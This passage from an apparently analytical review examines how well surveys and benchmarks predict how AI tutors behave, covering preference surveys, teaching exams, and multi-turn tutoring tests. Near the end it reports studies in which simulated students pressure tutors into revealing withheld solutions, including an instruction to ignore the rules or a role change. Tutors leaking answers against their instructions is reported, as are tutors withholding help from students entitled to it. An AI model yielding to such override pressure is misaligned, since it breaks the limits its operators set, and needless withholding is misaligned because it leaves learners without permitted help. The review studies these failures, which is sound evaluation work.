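| 143 | Portraying society's problems as unsolvable | −6.89 |
| 144 | Portraying Western culture as superior | −9.65 |

The choices were highly consistent. Autenrieth drew 10,000 random sets of three scenarios and found 22 cycles, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. The other 99.78% of the sets were transitive. If each choice were a coin toss, 75% would be transitive, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. The fitted utilities also predicted the preferred scenario in 9,554 of the 10,296 pairs, or 92.79%.

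Autenrieth concludes that GPT-5.1's answers aren't random and that the model has a structured set of educational values. The answers certainly aren't random, but how much structure they show depends on what they are compared with, and random choice is a weak comparison.

### Good practice against bad

A hypothetical model can tell only whether a scenario is good, neutral or bad. It always chooses the better kind and picks at random between two of the same kind. Its choices could form a cycle only when all three scenarios were of the same kind. That happens in 10.6% of triplets, and a quarter of those would be cycles. About 97.3% of its triplets would therefore be transitive, and a correct ranking of the three kinds would predict about 84% of its choices.

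GPT-5.1 did better than that on both measures, so it probably also has fairly stable preferences among the good scenarios and among the bad ones. But a model could get most of the way from 75% to 99.78% just by recognizing what a teacher is supposed to approve of. The three variants, which Autenrieth argues prevent socially desirable answers, could just as easily encourage them, because about two-thirds of the pairs compare a scenario with one of a better or worse kind.

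The pairs also differ from the choices a tutor faces. A tutor whose student is stuck might have to choose between giving a hint and explaining the same step. Only 144 of the 10,296 pairs (1.4%) compare two scenarios written for the same principle. The rest compare scenarios for different principles, such as adapting to a visual impairment and using examples from around the world, and a good tutor can do both.

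Autenrieth fitted the utilities to the same choices they then predict, so the 92.79% doesn't measure how well they predict new choices. Reusing the choices probably inflates the figure only a little, because there are so many of them and only 144 scenarios. Testing the utilities on held-out pairs would show how much, but it would still only show how well survey answers predict other survey answers.

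Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, question whether a single ranking can describe a model's preferences. They asked seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to choose repeatedly between jokes, between people in moral dilemmas, and between answers to factual questions. They also used a stricter test than counting cycles. Suppose a model prefers x to y 90% of the time, y to z 90% of the time, and x to z 60% of the time. These preferences contain no cycle, but they fail the stricter test, because a model with a single ranking and independent random noise would prefer x to z at least 90% of the time.

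Such violations were too large to be due to chance in nearly all combinations of model and task, and fixing the wording and order of the options didn't remove them. A mixture of several rankings often fitted the choices better than a single ranking did. The exceptions included Google's Gemma 4 31B, which seemed to need only one ranking for the moral dilemmas. The test assumes that every option is equally noisy, which Autenrieth's model doesn't assume. It also didn't cover GPT-5.1 or teaching. Still, if GPT-5.1 also mixes several rankings, its average over ten answers could be stable while students, who get one reply at a time, are tutored in noticeably different ways.

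### Agreement and disagreement with the experts

Autenrieth rates GPT-5.1's agreement with the experts as high or very high on seven principles that they endorsed. He bases these ratings on which scenarios came near the top or bottom of the model's ranking. For example, he counts the model as tolerant of errors because it rejected treating students in terms of their deficits. He doesn't report a correlation between the experts' ratings and the model's utilities. A correlation might not have been very informative, because the experts' median rating was 9 out of 9 in seven of the eight areas.

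Some of the agreement also came from how the questions were written. The survey described one AI that followed a principle the experts had endorsed and another that broke it, and GPT-5.1 preferred the first. The result is still useful because the survey would probably catch a model that favored classifying children by performance, though few current models are likely to do so.

Autenrieth is more interested in the firm positions GPT-5.1 took where the experts were divided. Scenarios about emotions won 60% of their comparisons, more than any other area, although the experts agreed on none of the principles behind them. He interprets this as a preference for emotional responsiveness, which about half the panel distrusted. He thinks a model can't avoid taking a position here, because any reply to a frustrated student either offers support or doesn't. He asks what developers should align a model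 to when people disagree.

The 60% win rate is weak evidence for the preference. It averages over only twelve scenarios, including the neutral and bad ones. If the bad scenarios about emotions were only tactless, while those in other areas were as objectionable as cultural superiority, the emotional area would win more comparisons even if the model cared no more about emotions. The experts also disagreed most sharply about whether the AI or a human should comfort the student, and a win rate for the whole area doesn't measure that. Giving the model the same two options that the experts saw would be a better test.

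His other example has a similar problem. GPT-5.1 had a strongly negative utility for false balance (−6.28) and a positive one for separating facts from opinions (+5.15). Of the 17 experts Autenrieth asked about conveying values, five favored doing so actively, three favored neutrality, and nine thought both were important. But a teacher who stays neutral about values can still refuse to present a settled fact as an open question, so the model's answers are compatible with any of the three positions.

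### Would the preferences show up in a lesson?

Autenrieth says he doesn't know whether the preferences his method records in standardized choices predict behavior in "complex, iterative educational interactions," and that this needs further research. By the standard of compatibility, the survey is a distant match for tutoring. Its scenarios describe actions but mostly leave out the student, the exercise and the moment in the conversation, and the model judges what an AI does without doing it itself.

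Two findings by Mazeika and colleagues, though not about teaching, give some reason to expect GPT-5.1's survey answers to predict how it tutors. They found that larger models increasingly act on their measured utilities in open-ended tasks. They also found representations of the utilities inside the models, which makes it less likely that a preference exists only as an answer to a survey question.

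Autenrieth also cites their finding that the utilities of more capable models become more alike, and suggests that other large models may share GPT-5.1's educational preferences. If they do, his results would be more general, but the survey would be less useful for choosing a tutor. He couldn't test this because he surveyed only one model, but he planned to compare GPT-5.1 with Claude, Gemini and open models in early 2026.

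He also expects the design of the interaction to matter. An open conversation may let the model ask questions and the student explore, while a tightly constrained one may suppress this. He worries that students who already know how to learn independently will get more of the guidance that GPT-5.1 favors, and that others will get less. For instance, a student who asks only for the answer leaves the model little room to encourage discovery. If he is right, the same survey answer would predict different tutoring for different students.

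The language of the survey could also affect the result. Autenrieth consulted the experts and questioned the model entirely in German, and wrote the scenarios with German educational traditions in mind. Mazeika and colleagues tried their questions in seven languages, but German wasn't one of them. Autenrieth has published the scenarios, the code and all 102,960 answers, so another researcher could give the same survey to several models in several languages and then record each one tutoring.

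### Other surveys that cast models as teachers

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EMNLP*, did test more than one language, and their results suggest that researchers should not rely on one language alone. They told 14 models to play a teacher and rate how well each statement in two personality questionnaires described them. One questionnaire was an existing scale for teachers that the researchers had doubled to 78 statements, and the other was a general 60-item inventory. They compared the models' results with those of 100 working teachers.

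The models resembled idealized teachers, scoring higher than the humans for honesty and humility and lower for emotionality. They also rated themselves lower on some statements about empathy and resilience. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that rating scales may lead models to give socially desirable answers, and recommend forced choices or situational judgment tests instead.

They then presented the models with 88 dilemmas, such as a conflict between a student's confidentiality and a school's rules, and asked what they would do and why. The models wrote their own answers, which is closer to teaching than rating a statement is. Nine human experts assigned each answer to one of three levels of moral reasoning based on psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory. Level 1 is about avoiding punishment or serving one's own interests, level 2 is about following society's rules, and level 3 is about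 universal principles.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, averaged 2.00 in English and 2.93 in Chinese, which moved it from near the bottom of the 14 models to the top. GPT-4.1's average fell slightly, from 2.75 to 2.64. Across all 14 models, the published averages for the two languages correlate at about −.49, so models that scored higher in English tended to score lower in Chinese. That correlation depends heavily on five models that scored almost exactly 2 in English, and with so few models it could be due to chance. Still, the results show no sign that the English scores rank the models correctly for a school that teaches in Chinese.

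This study did not observe any teaching, because each dilemma got a single written answer and no student replied to it. In a further test, models told to play a bad teacher often gave harmful replies to a student's remark, but these were also single replies.

*From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*, a review of 70 studies of language models in education (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), describes TeacherComp, another attempt to measure models against what people expect of teachers. Liuying Gong, Jingyuan Chen and Fei Wu gave six OpenAI models 14 psychological scales as questions and answers and compared the results with human norms. The models had raised scores on the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. These results fit badly with the idealized personalities that Jiang and colleagues found, but the two studies used different models and scales, so they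 don't strictly contradict each other. Neither set of scores came from observing a model with a student, so they can't show which description, if either, fits its tutoring.

In *Measuring the Professional Educational Competence of Foundation Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 10,012 questions from teacher certification and recruitment exams in the United States, China and India. The questions test what a model knows about teaching, not what it prefers, and this study also didn't observe models teaching. Li and colleagues say their test isn't intended to establish that a model is ready for use.

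The largest comparison with humans is *Teachers' Perceived Benefits and Risks of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2026). It used 278,383 teachers' answers to an international survey by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries. The teachers rated five possible benefits of AI in education, such as help with lesson plans, and five risks, such as threats to students' privacy, on a four-point scale. Tao and colleagues gave the same items to models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and told them to respond as a teacher. They tested each model with more and with less reasoning before the answer.

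The models mostly overstated both the benefits and the risks. GPT-5.2 rated the risks higher than teachers did in any of the 55 countries. The answers were very repeatable, so a reliability check alone would not have revealed the overstatement. In six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, at least seven of the ten items got the same answer in all ten runs.

Tao and colleagues also told the models which country the teacher came from. Most hardly changed their ratings of the benefits, but Google's Gemini 3 Flash did. With reasoning turned off, its ratings correlated at .71 with those of real teachers across countries, the best result of any model. Yet its ratings were also the least accurate, differing from the teachers' by an average of .70 points on the four-point scale. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku was off by only .38, but its ratings barely reflected which countries'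 teachers were more enthusiastic. A ministry that used Gemini to guess where teachers would welcome AI might get the order of countries roughly right and still badly overestimate teachers' enthusiasm. The audit asked for opinions about AI in schools and involved no teaching, so even a model that matched the teachers perfectly could be a poor tutor.

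## Seven models scored on teaching knowledge, attitude and skill

None of these surveys also tested how the models teach, so none can show whether the answers rank models correctly. *OpenLearnLM Benchmark* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It presents a benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models, and scores seven models from American and Chinese companies on their knowledge of teaching, their attitude, and written teaching tasks.

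### How OpenLearnLM makes its scores

The knowledge score is the percentage of multiple-choice questions a model answers correctly. The questions on pedagogy (the methods and practice of teaching) come from Chilean and Korean teacher exams.

The attitude score comes from only three situations. In one, a student asks whether a scientific theory is just an unproven hypothesis. In another, a student who has memorized a formula without understanding it asks whether that is good enough. In the third, a student who is out of time asks the model to turn a pasted group chat into a homework report. The model replies as the teacher, and an AI judge rates the reply on four questions per situation, such as whether it explores the student's thinking before explaining. That makes 12 items, each scored out of 10 and averaged over ten replies.

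Despite its name, this score is closer to a situational judgment test than to a survey. The model writes its own answers and is never asked what it values. By the standard of compatibility, the score should predict teaching better than a rating of "students should think for themselves" would. But only four of the 12 items are about how to teach. The others cover how the reply presents knowledge, and matters such as privacy and cheating.

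For the skill score, each model did about 6,300 tasks written by GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model. Nearly all required a long written answer, which an AI judge scored out of 10 against a rubric for that kind of task. The tasks fall into six areas, of which "Learning" is the closest to tutoring. It includes explaining a concept at the student's level, asking Socratic follow-up questions and coaching students on how to study. However, the Learning score partly measures role-play, because in 37% of the tasks in the full Learning collection the model has to play a learner, for instance one who voices a common misconception so that an instructor can practice correcting it.

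The table gives the three scores that matter here, with each model's rank in parentheses. Tied models share the average of their ranks.

| Model | Pedagogical knowledge | Attitude | Learning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86.1% (4.5) | 8.45 (6) | 8.88 (1) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.1% (3) | 8.84 (2) | 8.79 (2) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.6% (6) | 8.56 (5) | 8.76 (3.5) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.2% (7) | 8.77 (3) | 8.76 (3.5) |
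| Grok 4.1 Fast | 86.1% (4.5) | 8.87 (1) | 8.67 (5) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% (1) | 7.91 (7) | 8.55 (6) |
| GLM-4.7 | 87.5% (2) | 8.68 (4) | 8.45 (7) |

### How well one score ranks the models on another

A rank correlation measures how far two scores put the models in the same order. It is the ordinary correlation applied to ranks instead of scores. With no ties, it equals

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

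where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Lee and colleagues don't report rank correlations, so the ones below are new calculations from their published scores.

The rank differences between attitude and Learning tasks, in table order, are 5, 0, 1.5, 0.5, 4, 1 and 3. Their squares add up to 53.5, so the formula gives 1 − 321/336, or .045. Correcting for the tie between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek lowers this to .04. The same calculation for pedagogical knowledge and Learning tasks gives −.49.

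The model with the better attitude score also did better on the Learning tasks in 10 of the 20 pairs without a tie, as often as expected by chance. The model with the higher score for pedagogical knowledge did better in only 6 of 19 pairs.

Seven models are too few to show that attitude is useless or that knowledge does harm. With that sample size, a rank correlation has to be beyond about ±.79 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The approximate 95% confidence interval is −.75 to +.78 for the correlation of .04, and −.9 to +.4 for the correlation of −.49. These data are consistent with the attitude score being either a very good guide to the Learning score or a badly misleading one.

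The scores are also close together. Only .43 points on a ten-point scale separate the best and worst models on the Learning tasks, and six of the seven attitude scores lie within .42 points of each other. Gemini's is the exception, and removing it would change the ordinary correlation between attitude and Learning from the +.26 that Lee and colleagues report to −.30.

More seriously, an appendix to the paper gives different attitude scores for the same models. There, Kimi, DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 tie for first with 9.00 in every category, and Grok drops from first to sixth. With those scores, the rank correlation between attitude and the Learning tasks is +.62 instead of +.04. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so a reader can't tell which figure is correct.

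Lee and colleagues also found that Grok and Gemini, which had the highest and lowest attitude scores, answered less consistently than the others when told the conversation was private, but this result is based on only two items.

Even a strong correlation would not have settled whether survey answers predict tutoring, because tutoring involves more than a single written answer. A model can write an excellent Socratic question and still give the student the answer three turns later, when the student says the question made no sense and asks again. Both scores also come from AI judges, whose shared biases could make the scores agree for reasons unrelated to teaching.

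### Exams for teachers

Most of OpenLearnLM's pedagogy questions come from an earlier test, the Pedagogy Benchmark. Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues built it from exams set by Chile's education ministry and described it in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025). One question is about how a preschool teacher could tell that children can communicate the properties of natural things. The right answer is a child who rubs some seeds and says "Prickly," and a wrong one is a child who draws stones of different sizes.

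The 97 models tested got between 28% and 89% of the general questions right. Teachers would get an estimated 50%, but this figure is rough because the ministry doesn't publish results for individual questions. The test gives very consistent scores. In 20 runs on eight models, no model's accuracy had a standard deviation above 0.43 percentage points.

It is less certain what the test measures. Scores on a separate set of questions about special needs correlated at .94 with the general scores. Lelièvre and colleagues didn't compare either set with tests of general knowledge, and they acknowledge that the scores may partly reflect how good a model is at factual multiple-choice questions. They suspect that knowledge and practice are related in models, as there is evidence they are in teachers, and argue that a model that teaches well can probably also answer questions about teaching. This is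 plausible, but a school needs to know whether a model that answers well will also teach well. They didn't test that, and hope others will. Among the human tutors described earlier, scores in training lessons only modestly predicted performance in real sessions.

EDU 1.0, the test of 10,012 questions from American, Chinese and Indian teacher exams, is broader and more recent. Li and colleagues ran it on 36 model variants, counting a model with and without extended reasoning as two. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 96.5%. A variant's rank on one country's exams closely predicted its rank on the others, with rank correlations between .91 and .97.

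The test does little to separate the leading models, though. EDU 1.0 includes "teaching demonstrations" from the Chinese exam, which models complete in writing, without a class. The leading proprietary model, the leading large open one and the leading small open one scored within 0.4 points of each other on these. Li and colleagues then used only 1,050 questions, drawn from those that at least one proprietary, large open or leading small open model had got wrong. On those questions, the gap among leading models grew from 12.6 to 37.1 points and their order changed.

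Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, raised the score of one open model, Qwen3.6-35B, by 26 points on American mathematics questions. But it lowered the score by about 2 points on the Chinese exam's questions about pedagogical principles and on its interview questions. Improvements that help a model solve problems may therefore do little for its judgment about teaching.

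Developers can also train models directly for these exams. *Application-Driven Pedagogical Knowledge Optimization of Open-Source LLMs* (2026) describes models trained to know more about pedagogy but tests them only on the Pedagogy Benchmark. Recording the models tutoring before and after training could have shown whether better exam answers come with better teaching.

### Solving a problem and helping a student solve it

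More researchers have compared tutoring with knowledge of the subject. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) had models solve school mathematics problems, then write the teacher's next turn in conversations with a student who had made a mistake. A small scoring model, trained to favor hints and questions over giving answers away, compared each turn with the one the human teacher had written. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the scoring model preferred its turn. As a check, the researchers had the scoring model compare novice teachers' replies with experts' improved versions, and it preferred the expert's version 84% of the time.

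Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, solved 88% of the problems but had a win rate of only 6%. Llama 3.2 3B, a small general model from Meta, solved 60% and had a win rate of 64%. Macina and colleagues conclude that subject expertise trades off against teaching. Their results don't support this very well, because LearnLM 1.5 Pro, a Google model designed for education, had the best solving score (94%) and tied for the best win rate (64%). Across all eight models, the two scores correlate at about −.06, or +.33 without the mathematics specialist. Yao, Zheng and Li, in *Beyond Helpfulness*, combined several of the benchmark's tasks into one score for solving and one for teaching and found a correlation of .42 across eight models. A weak positive relation fits these numbers better than a trade-off.

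Comparisons of closely related models provide better evidence that specializing a model in solving problems can make it a worse tutor. *From Solver to Tutor* (2026) reports that the general model Qwen2.5-72B outperformed its mathematics-tuned version in tutoring dialogue. In *CSTutorBench* (2026), which tests small models as programming tutors for beginners, two general Qwen models scored 79% and 78%, while a related model specialized for coding scored 52%.

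The system prompt also affects win rates. Those above come from a short prompt requesting a reply from "an experienced math teacher." When Macina and colleagues used a longer prompt that listed good teaching behaviors, such as asking guiding questions, GPT-4o's win rate rose from 50% to 82%, while LearnLM's rose only from 64% to 68%. The longer prompt would therefore change a school's choice from LearnLM to GPT-4o.

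*OmniEdu* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ran MathTutorBench and two other tutoring tests on newer models. The exam column gives scores on questions from China's college entrance exam.

| Model | Exam | MathTutorBench win rate | TutorBench | LongTutor teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 88% | 54% | 2.72 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 11% | 51% | 1.89 |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 20% | 64% | 2.17 |
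| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 6% | 46% | 1.62 |
| GLM-5.3 | 90% | 78% | 39% | 2.66 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have almost equal exam scores but are 77 points apart on MathTutorBench. GLM-5.3 has the lowest exam score of the five but the second-best win rate. A school can't use the exam scores to tell which of these models will respond to a mistake with a hint.

But the tutoring tests don't fully agree with each other either. LongTutor, which tests whether a model uses a student's learning history, ranks the five models in the same order as MathTutorBench. TutorBench ranks Kimi K3 first and GLM-5.3 last, and its rank correlation with MathTutorBench is only .20. One likely reason is that TutorBench also rewards clear explanations and feedback, while MathTutorBench's scoring model was trained to give higher scores to tutors that hold back. Scale Labs, which publishes a TutorBench leaderboard, reports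 that models average 53.4% at identifying correct and incorrect steps in a student's work but 37.4% at offering alternative solutions, examples and analogies. A survey that predicted scores on one of these tests well could easily fail to predict scores on another.

Liang and colleagues also trained three models of their own on about 70,000 examples of solving problems, diagnosing errors and guiding students. The smallest model's win rate rose from 20% to 76%, and its exam score rose from 89% to 90%. The two larger models also improved on both, so better tutoring doesn't have to reduce solving ability, although *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on tutoring dialogues did reduce it. But the three models gained only 1 to 3 points on TutorBench, so a large gain on one tutoring test may not carry over to another.

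None of these scores measures whether students learn. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on AI tutors, concludes that high scores for teaching quality aren't enough to show that students learn. MathTutorBench also scores only one turn, which the model adds to a conversation someone else conducted, and the student never answers it. Its results suggest that tutoring gets harder as a conversation goes on. Llama 3.1 70B's win rate fell from 63% to 49% when the conversation histories averaged about six turns instead of three, while LearnLM's stayed about the same.

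## Tutors that name a teaching method and then break it

MathTutorBench scores a single reply, but a tutor that claims to use a teaching method has to keep to it for a whole session. In *PedRAG*, Nkambou, Nfor and Kengne (2026) coded every tutor turn in simulated sessions where the tutor was supposed to use the Socratic method, leading the student to the answer by asking questions. They counted the turns that broke the method, including those that were factually correct.

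### A Socratic tutor that answers "56"

The study compared three tutors built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One was a baseline, one had a prompt telling it to teach Socratically, and one used PedRAG, a system that gives the tutor new instructions before every reply. Each taught four topics, one each from mathematics, science, programming and language, to three simulated students called Struggling Sarah, Curious Carlos and Anxious Alex. Four runs of each combination produced 144 sessions and 903 tutor turns, about six per session. A session ended when the student reached 80% understanding or gave up, or after 20 turns.

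PedRAG adapts retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant material and adds it to the model's prompt. That material is usually about the subject being taught, such as textbook passages, but PedRAG looks up rules about how to teach. GPT-4o first extracted 31 teaching actions and 47 rules for choosing among them from about 85 pages on the Socratic method. After each student message, a smaller model updates a record that includes the student's errors. A rule that matches the record determines the next action, and the tutor's next prompt includes an instruction to carry it out.

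The violation rate is

violation rate = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N) / N

where N is the number of tutor turns, and v is 1 for a turn that breaks at least one core principle of the method and 0 for any other turn. A turn that breaks three principles counts the same as a turn that breaks one. GPT-4o also did the coding, and graded how serious each violation was.

| Tutor | Violation rate | Turns with a critical violation | Sessions in which the simulated student reached mastery |
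|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.9% | 10.4% | 20.8% |
| Socratic prompt | 20.7% | 0% | 43.8% |
| PedRAG | 11.1% | 0% | 87.5% |

In one example, the student asks, "What is 7 times 8?" The baseline tutor answers 56. The tutor with the Socratic prompt also answers 56, then suggests working out why. PedRAG responds with questions about what the student knows about multiplying by 7 and whether there are any patterns. The evaluator rated the baseline's reply a critical violation but the prompted tutor's only a major one, because it at least sounded Socratic. The student gets the answer from both, so the 0% in the table doesn't mean the prompted tutor stopped giving answers.

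The study is indirect evidence about survey answers, because the researchers assigned GPT-4o a teaching method and didn't ask which one it favored. But an instruction should influence a tutor more than an opinion it gave in an earlier conversation, because the instruction is in the model's context whenever it writes a reply. If a Socratic prompt still leaves violations in a fifth of turns, a high rating for Socratic teaching on a questionnaire probably guarantees little about how the model will tutor.

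The exact rates are less reliable. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may follow such a prompt better. It also graded its own replies, using a rubric drawn from the same texts as PedRAG's rules. PedRAG's tutor was therefore working from something close to the rubric, which probably raised its scores.

Breaking the Socratic method can also be better teaching when a student is frustrated, as Nkambou and colleagues acknowledge. They attribute about 40% of PedRAG's remaining violations to Socratic questions it asked frustrated students who needed direct support. The violation rate therefore counts both too much help and too little.

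### From one turn to a whole session

If turns were independent, a violation rate of 20.7% per turn would mean that about 90% of the prompted tutor's ten-turn sessions (1 − .793^10) contain at least one violation.

| Tutor | 5 turns | 10 turns | 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 87% | 98% | over 99% |
| Socratic prompt | 69% | 90% | 99% |
| PedRAG | 44% | 69% | 90% |

Violations are probably not independent from turn to turn, though. Some students push harder than others, and a student who has been given one answer may ask for the next. Violations would then cluster in certain sessions, and more sessions would have none. Suppose the prompted tutor breaks the method on 5% of turns with half its students and on 36.4% with the rest. The average is still 20.7%, but only about 70% of ten-turn sessions would contain a violation. If the tutor broke the method on every turn of some sessions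 and never in the others, the share would be 21%.

The published results allow a check for clustering, though only a rough one because sessions differed in length. If turns were independent and every session had about six, the prompted tutor's violation rate would vary between sessions with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. In the two-group example, the standard deviation would be about 22 points. The reported figure is 16.0, so violations don't seem to have clustered much among these three simulated students. The check can't detect a risk that rises from turn to turn in every session, which would make long sessions worse than the table implies.

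### What happens when the student keeps asking

Nkambou and colleagues argue that a prompt loses influence as the conversation grows, but they don't report violations by turn number. *Drift No More?* (2025) gives a small example of this outside tutoring. The small model Llama 3.1 8B had to follow fixed constraints while later instructions increasingly conflicted with them. It exceeded the word limit on the second and third turns, then complied again after a reminder on the fourth. GPT-4.1 complied throughout. PedRAG writes a new prompt for every turn, so part of its advantage may come from reminding the tutor of its task rather than from the particular rules it retrieves. The study didn't include a tutor that received the same Socratic reminder on every turn, which would have separated the two explanations.

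In the tests of scaffolding collapse mentioned earlier, Shao and colleagues had another model press the tutor for up to 16 turns on each of 500 problems. Collapse included giving away the answer, explaining too much, no longer asking questions, ignoring a misconception and abandoning the role of tutor. Their trained model collapsed in 32% of dialogues, after more than nine turns on average. If the risk were the same at every turn, that average would be about eight, so the risk may grow as the dialogue goes on, although the difference is small. They also ran scripted dialogues through a model and found that its internal state had begun to shift one tutor turn before the scripted collapse, which is another reason to doubt that turns are independent.

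How soon a tutor reveals the answer also depends on how the student asks. Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, gave tutors the solutions to school mathematics problems and told them not to reveal them. When students invented reasons why seeing the answer would help them learn, the tutors revealed it in 74% of conversations on average, after about five turns. Emotional pressure was the least effective approach, and tutors that revealed the answer under it took nearly ten turns. A test that stopped after three turns would have missed many of the leaks. Most of these tutors were older open models, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

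A single message can also lead a model to give a solution it should withhold. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, gave models linear algebra problems, each with a list of the concepts the student had and hadn't mastered. A tutor should withhold the solution from a student who lacks a concept the problem requires, but may give it to a student who has mastered them all. The researchers tested 200 of the 9,087 student-problem pairs, first without pressure and then with either an instruction to ignore the rules and answer directly or a role other than tutor. The first three columns of figures show how often each model withheld the solution when it should have. The last shows how often, without pressure, it gave the solution to students who were ready for it.

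| Model | No pressure | Told to answer | Given a new role | Solved for students who were ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 90% | 74% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 92% | 66% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | 32% | 24% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 17% | 4% | 98% |

Without pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro seems the most reliable of the four models at withholding answers, but under pressure it is by far the least reliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 does better under pressure, but partly because it tends to withhold solutions from everyone, including students who don't need the practice. Among the eight proprietary models tested, the rank correlation between withholding without pressure and withholding under the more effective kind of pressure is −.45. An appendix lists GPT-5's score without pressure as 100% instead of 91%, which would change the correlation to +.16. With so few models,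 neither correlation is reliably different from zero. Still, if a model's behavior with undemanding students doesn't predict how it will treat insistent ones, a questionnaire is unlikely to do better.

Milder pressure had less effect. When students falsely claimed to know the missing concepts, Gemini 2.5 Flash withheld solutions 74% of the time instead of 94%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 hardly changed. SHAPE scores only one reply, so it doesn't test whether they would have kept withholding solutions after a second or third request.

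Both models withheld the answer more often when the system added a step before replying. This step compared the concepts the problem required with those the student had mastered, then sent the request to either a tutor or a solver. Under the more effective kind of pressure, it raised the rate of withholding from 24% to 92% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 4% to 77% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The underlying models were the same, so a survey of either one couldn't have predicted its results both with and without the step. However, the system had an exact list of what each student knew, which a real tutor would have to work out.

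*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) takes a similar approach in a working tutor for two university programming courses. Ordinary code limits how much help each reply may give, on an eight-step ladder from encouragement to a full solution. The code never reads the student's message, so pleading can't raise the limit. At first, about 77% of replies to scripted students who pressed for answers stayed within the limit. As Pisan fixed each problem, the violations became subtler. For example, when the tutor no longer wrote code for the student, it would describe the exact bug in words instead.

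The final run reached 100%, but each run had only about two dozen turns. A tutor that passes all 24 turns could still have a true violation rate of nearly 12%, and at that rate about 70% of ten-turn sessions would contain a violation if turns were independent. Pisan also tuned the system on the same scripted students as in the final run, so new students might expose weaknesses that these didn't.

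### Knowing when to help and when to push

A tutor can also fail by withholding too much. In Pisan's first run, an automatic check sent back 43% of the replies to students who were honestly asking for help, partly because the limit was too low for someone debugging their own code. A good tutor has to judge what the student needs at that moment, and a count of Socratic violations doesn't measure that judgment.

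Zhang, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *When Help is Unhelpful*, built a test called TutorMoments from recordings of human tutors working online with American children in grades 2 to 7, mostly on mathematics. Experienced teachers marked moments when the tutor should make the work more accessible, for instance because the student had a misconception, and moments when the tutor should demand more, for instance because the student kept answering correctly. The researchers chose 260 moments of each kind, gave a model the conversation up to that point, and let it take over for three turns with a simulated student.

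An AI judge coded whether the tutor supported the student, whether it pushed for harder thinking, and whether it gave more help than necessary. A tutor got no credit for any moment when it helped too much. The table shows how often each tutor did what the teachers recommended.

| Tutor | Support, plain prompt | Push, plain prompt | Support, detailed prompt | Push, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
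| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 21% | 86% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 22% | 90% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 16% | 89% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27% | 5% | 77% | 53% |

The plain prompt told the model to use "everything you know about what makes great tutoring," so it is a good test of whether a model acts on what it knows about teaching without further guidance. The models mostly didn't, and GPT-5.5 helped too much at 83% of all moments. GPT-5.1, an earlier model in the same series, strongly favored guided discovery in Autenrieth's survey, but comparing two different models can't show that either contradicts itself.

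The detailed prompt explained the trade-off between supporting and pushing, and every model improved sharply. The seven models' ranking on pushing stayed fairly similar, with a rank correlation of .64 between the two prompts. A test with one prompt might therefore give a reasonable idea of which model is better under another, but a very poor estimate of how often each one gets it right.

Higher scores didn't always come from better judgment. The researchers also measured how much each tutor's mix of actions differed between the two kinds of moment. With the detailed prompt, Claude Opus 4.8's score for pushing quadrupled, but that difference barely changed. The model seems to have asked students to justify their answers more often overall, without becoming much better at choosing when to ask.

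The human tutors scored 46% for support and 18% for pushing, but comparing them with the AI tutors isn't fair because teachers had deliberately marked moments that human tutors handled badly. The judge also caught only 55% of the pushes that teachers had described in the human sessions, so the true rates of pushing are probably higher than the table shows. The original sessions averaged 384 turns, counting both speakers. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) reports that tutoring tests usually stop at 16 to 20 turns, and describes an evaluation that runs to a hundred. TutorMoments scores its three new turns together, so it can't show whether a tutor gives more away as a student persists.

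KMP-Bench, the test introduced in *From Solver to Tutor*, gives the model a written tutoring dialogue that stops before one of the tutor's turns. It specifies which of six principles the model's reply should follow: challenge, explanation, modelling (showing how to do something), practice, questioning or feedback. An AI judge compares the reply with the tutor's original reply on four general criteria and three for each principle involved. The judge agreed with human experts on 89.8% of criteria in a sample of 300 replies.

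Models were much better at some principles than at others. Google's LearnLM 2.0 Flash beat the original reply on 77% of the criteria for challenge but only 25% of those for modelling. GPT-4o did the reverse, scoring 43% for challenge and 58% for modelling. A model that is good at holding back may therefore be poor at demonstrating a method, even when told to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 did best overall, at about 73% each.

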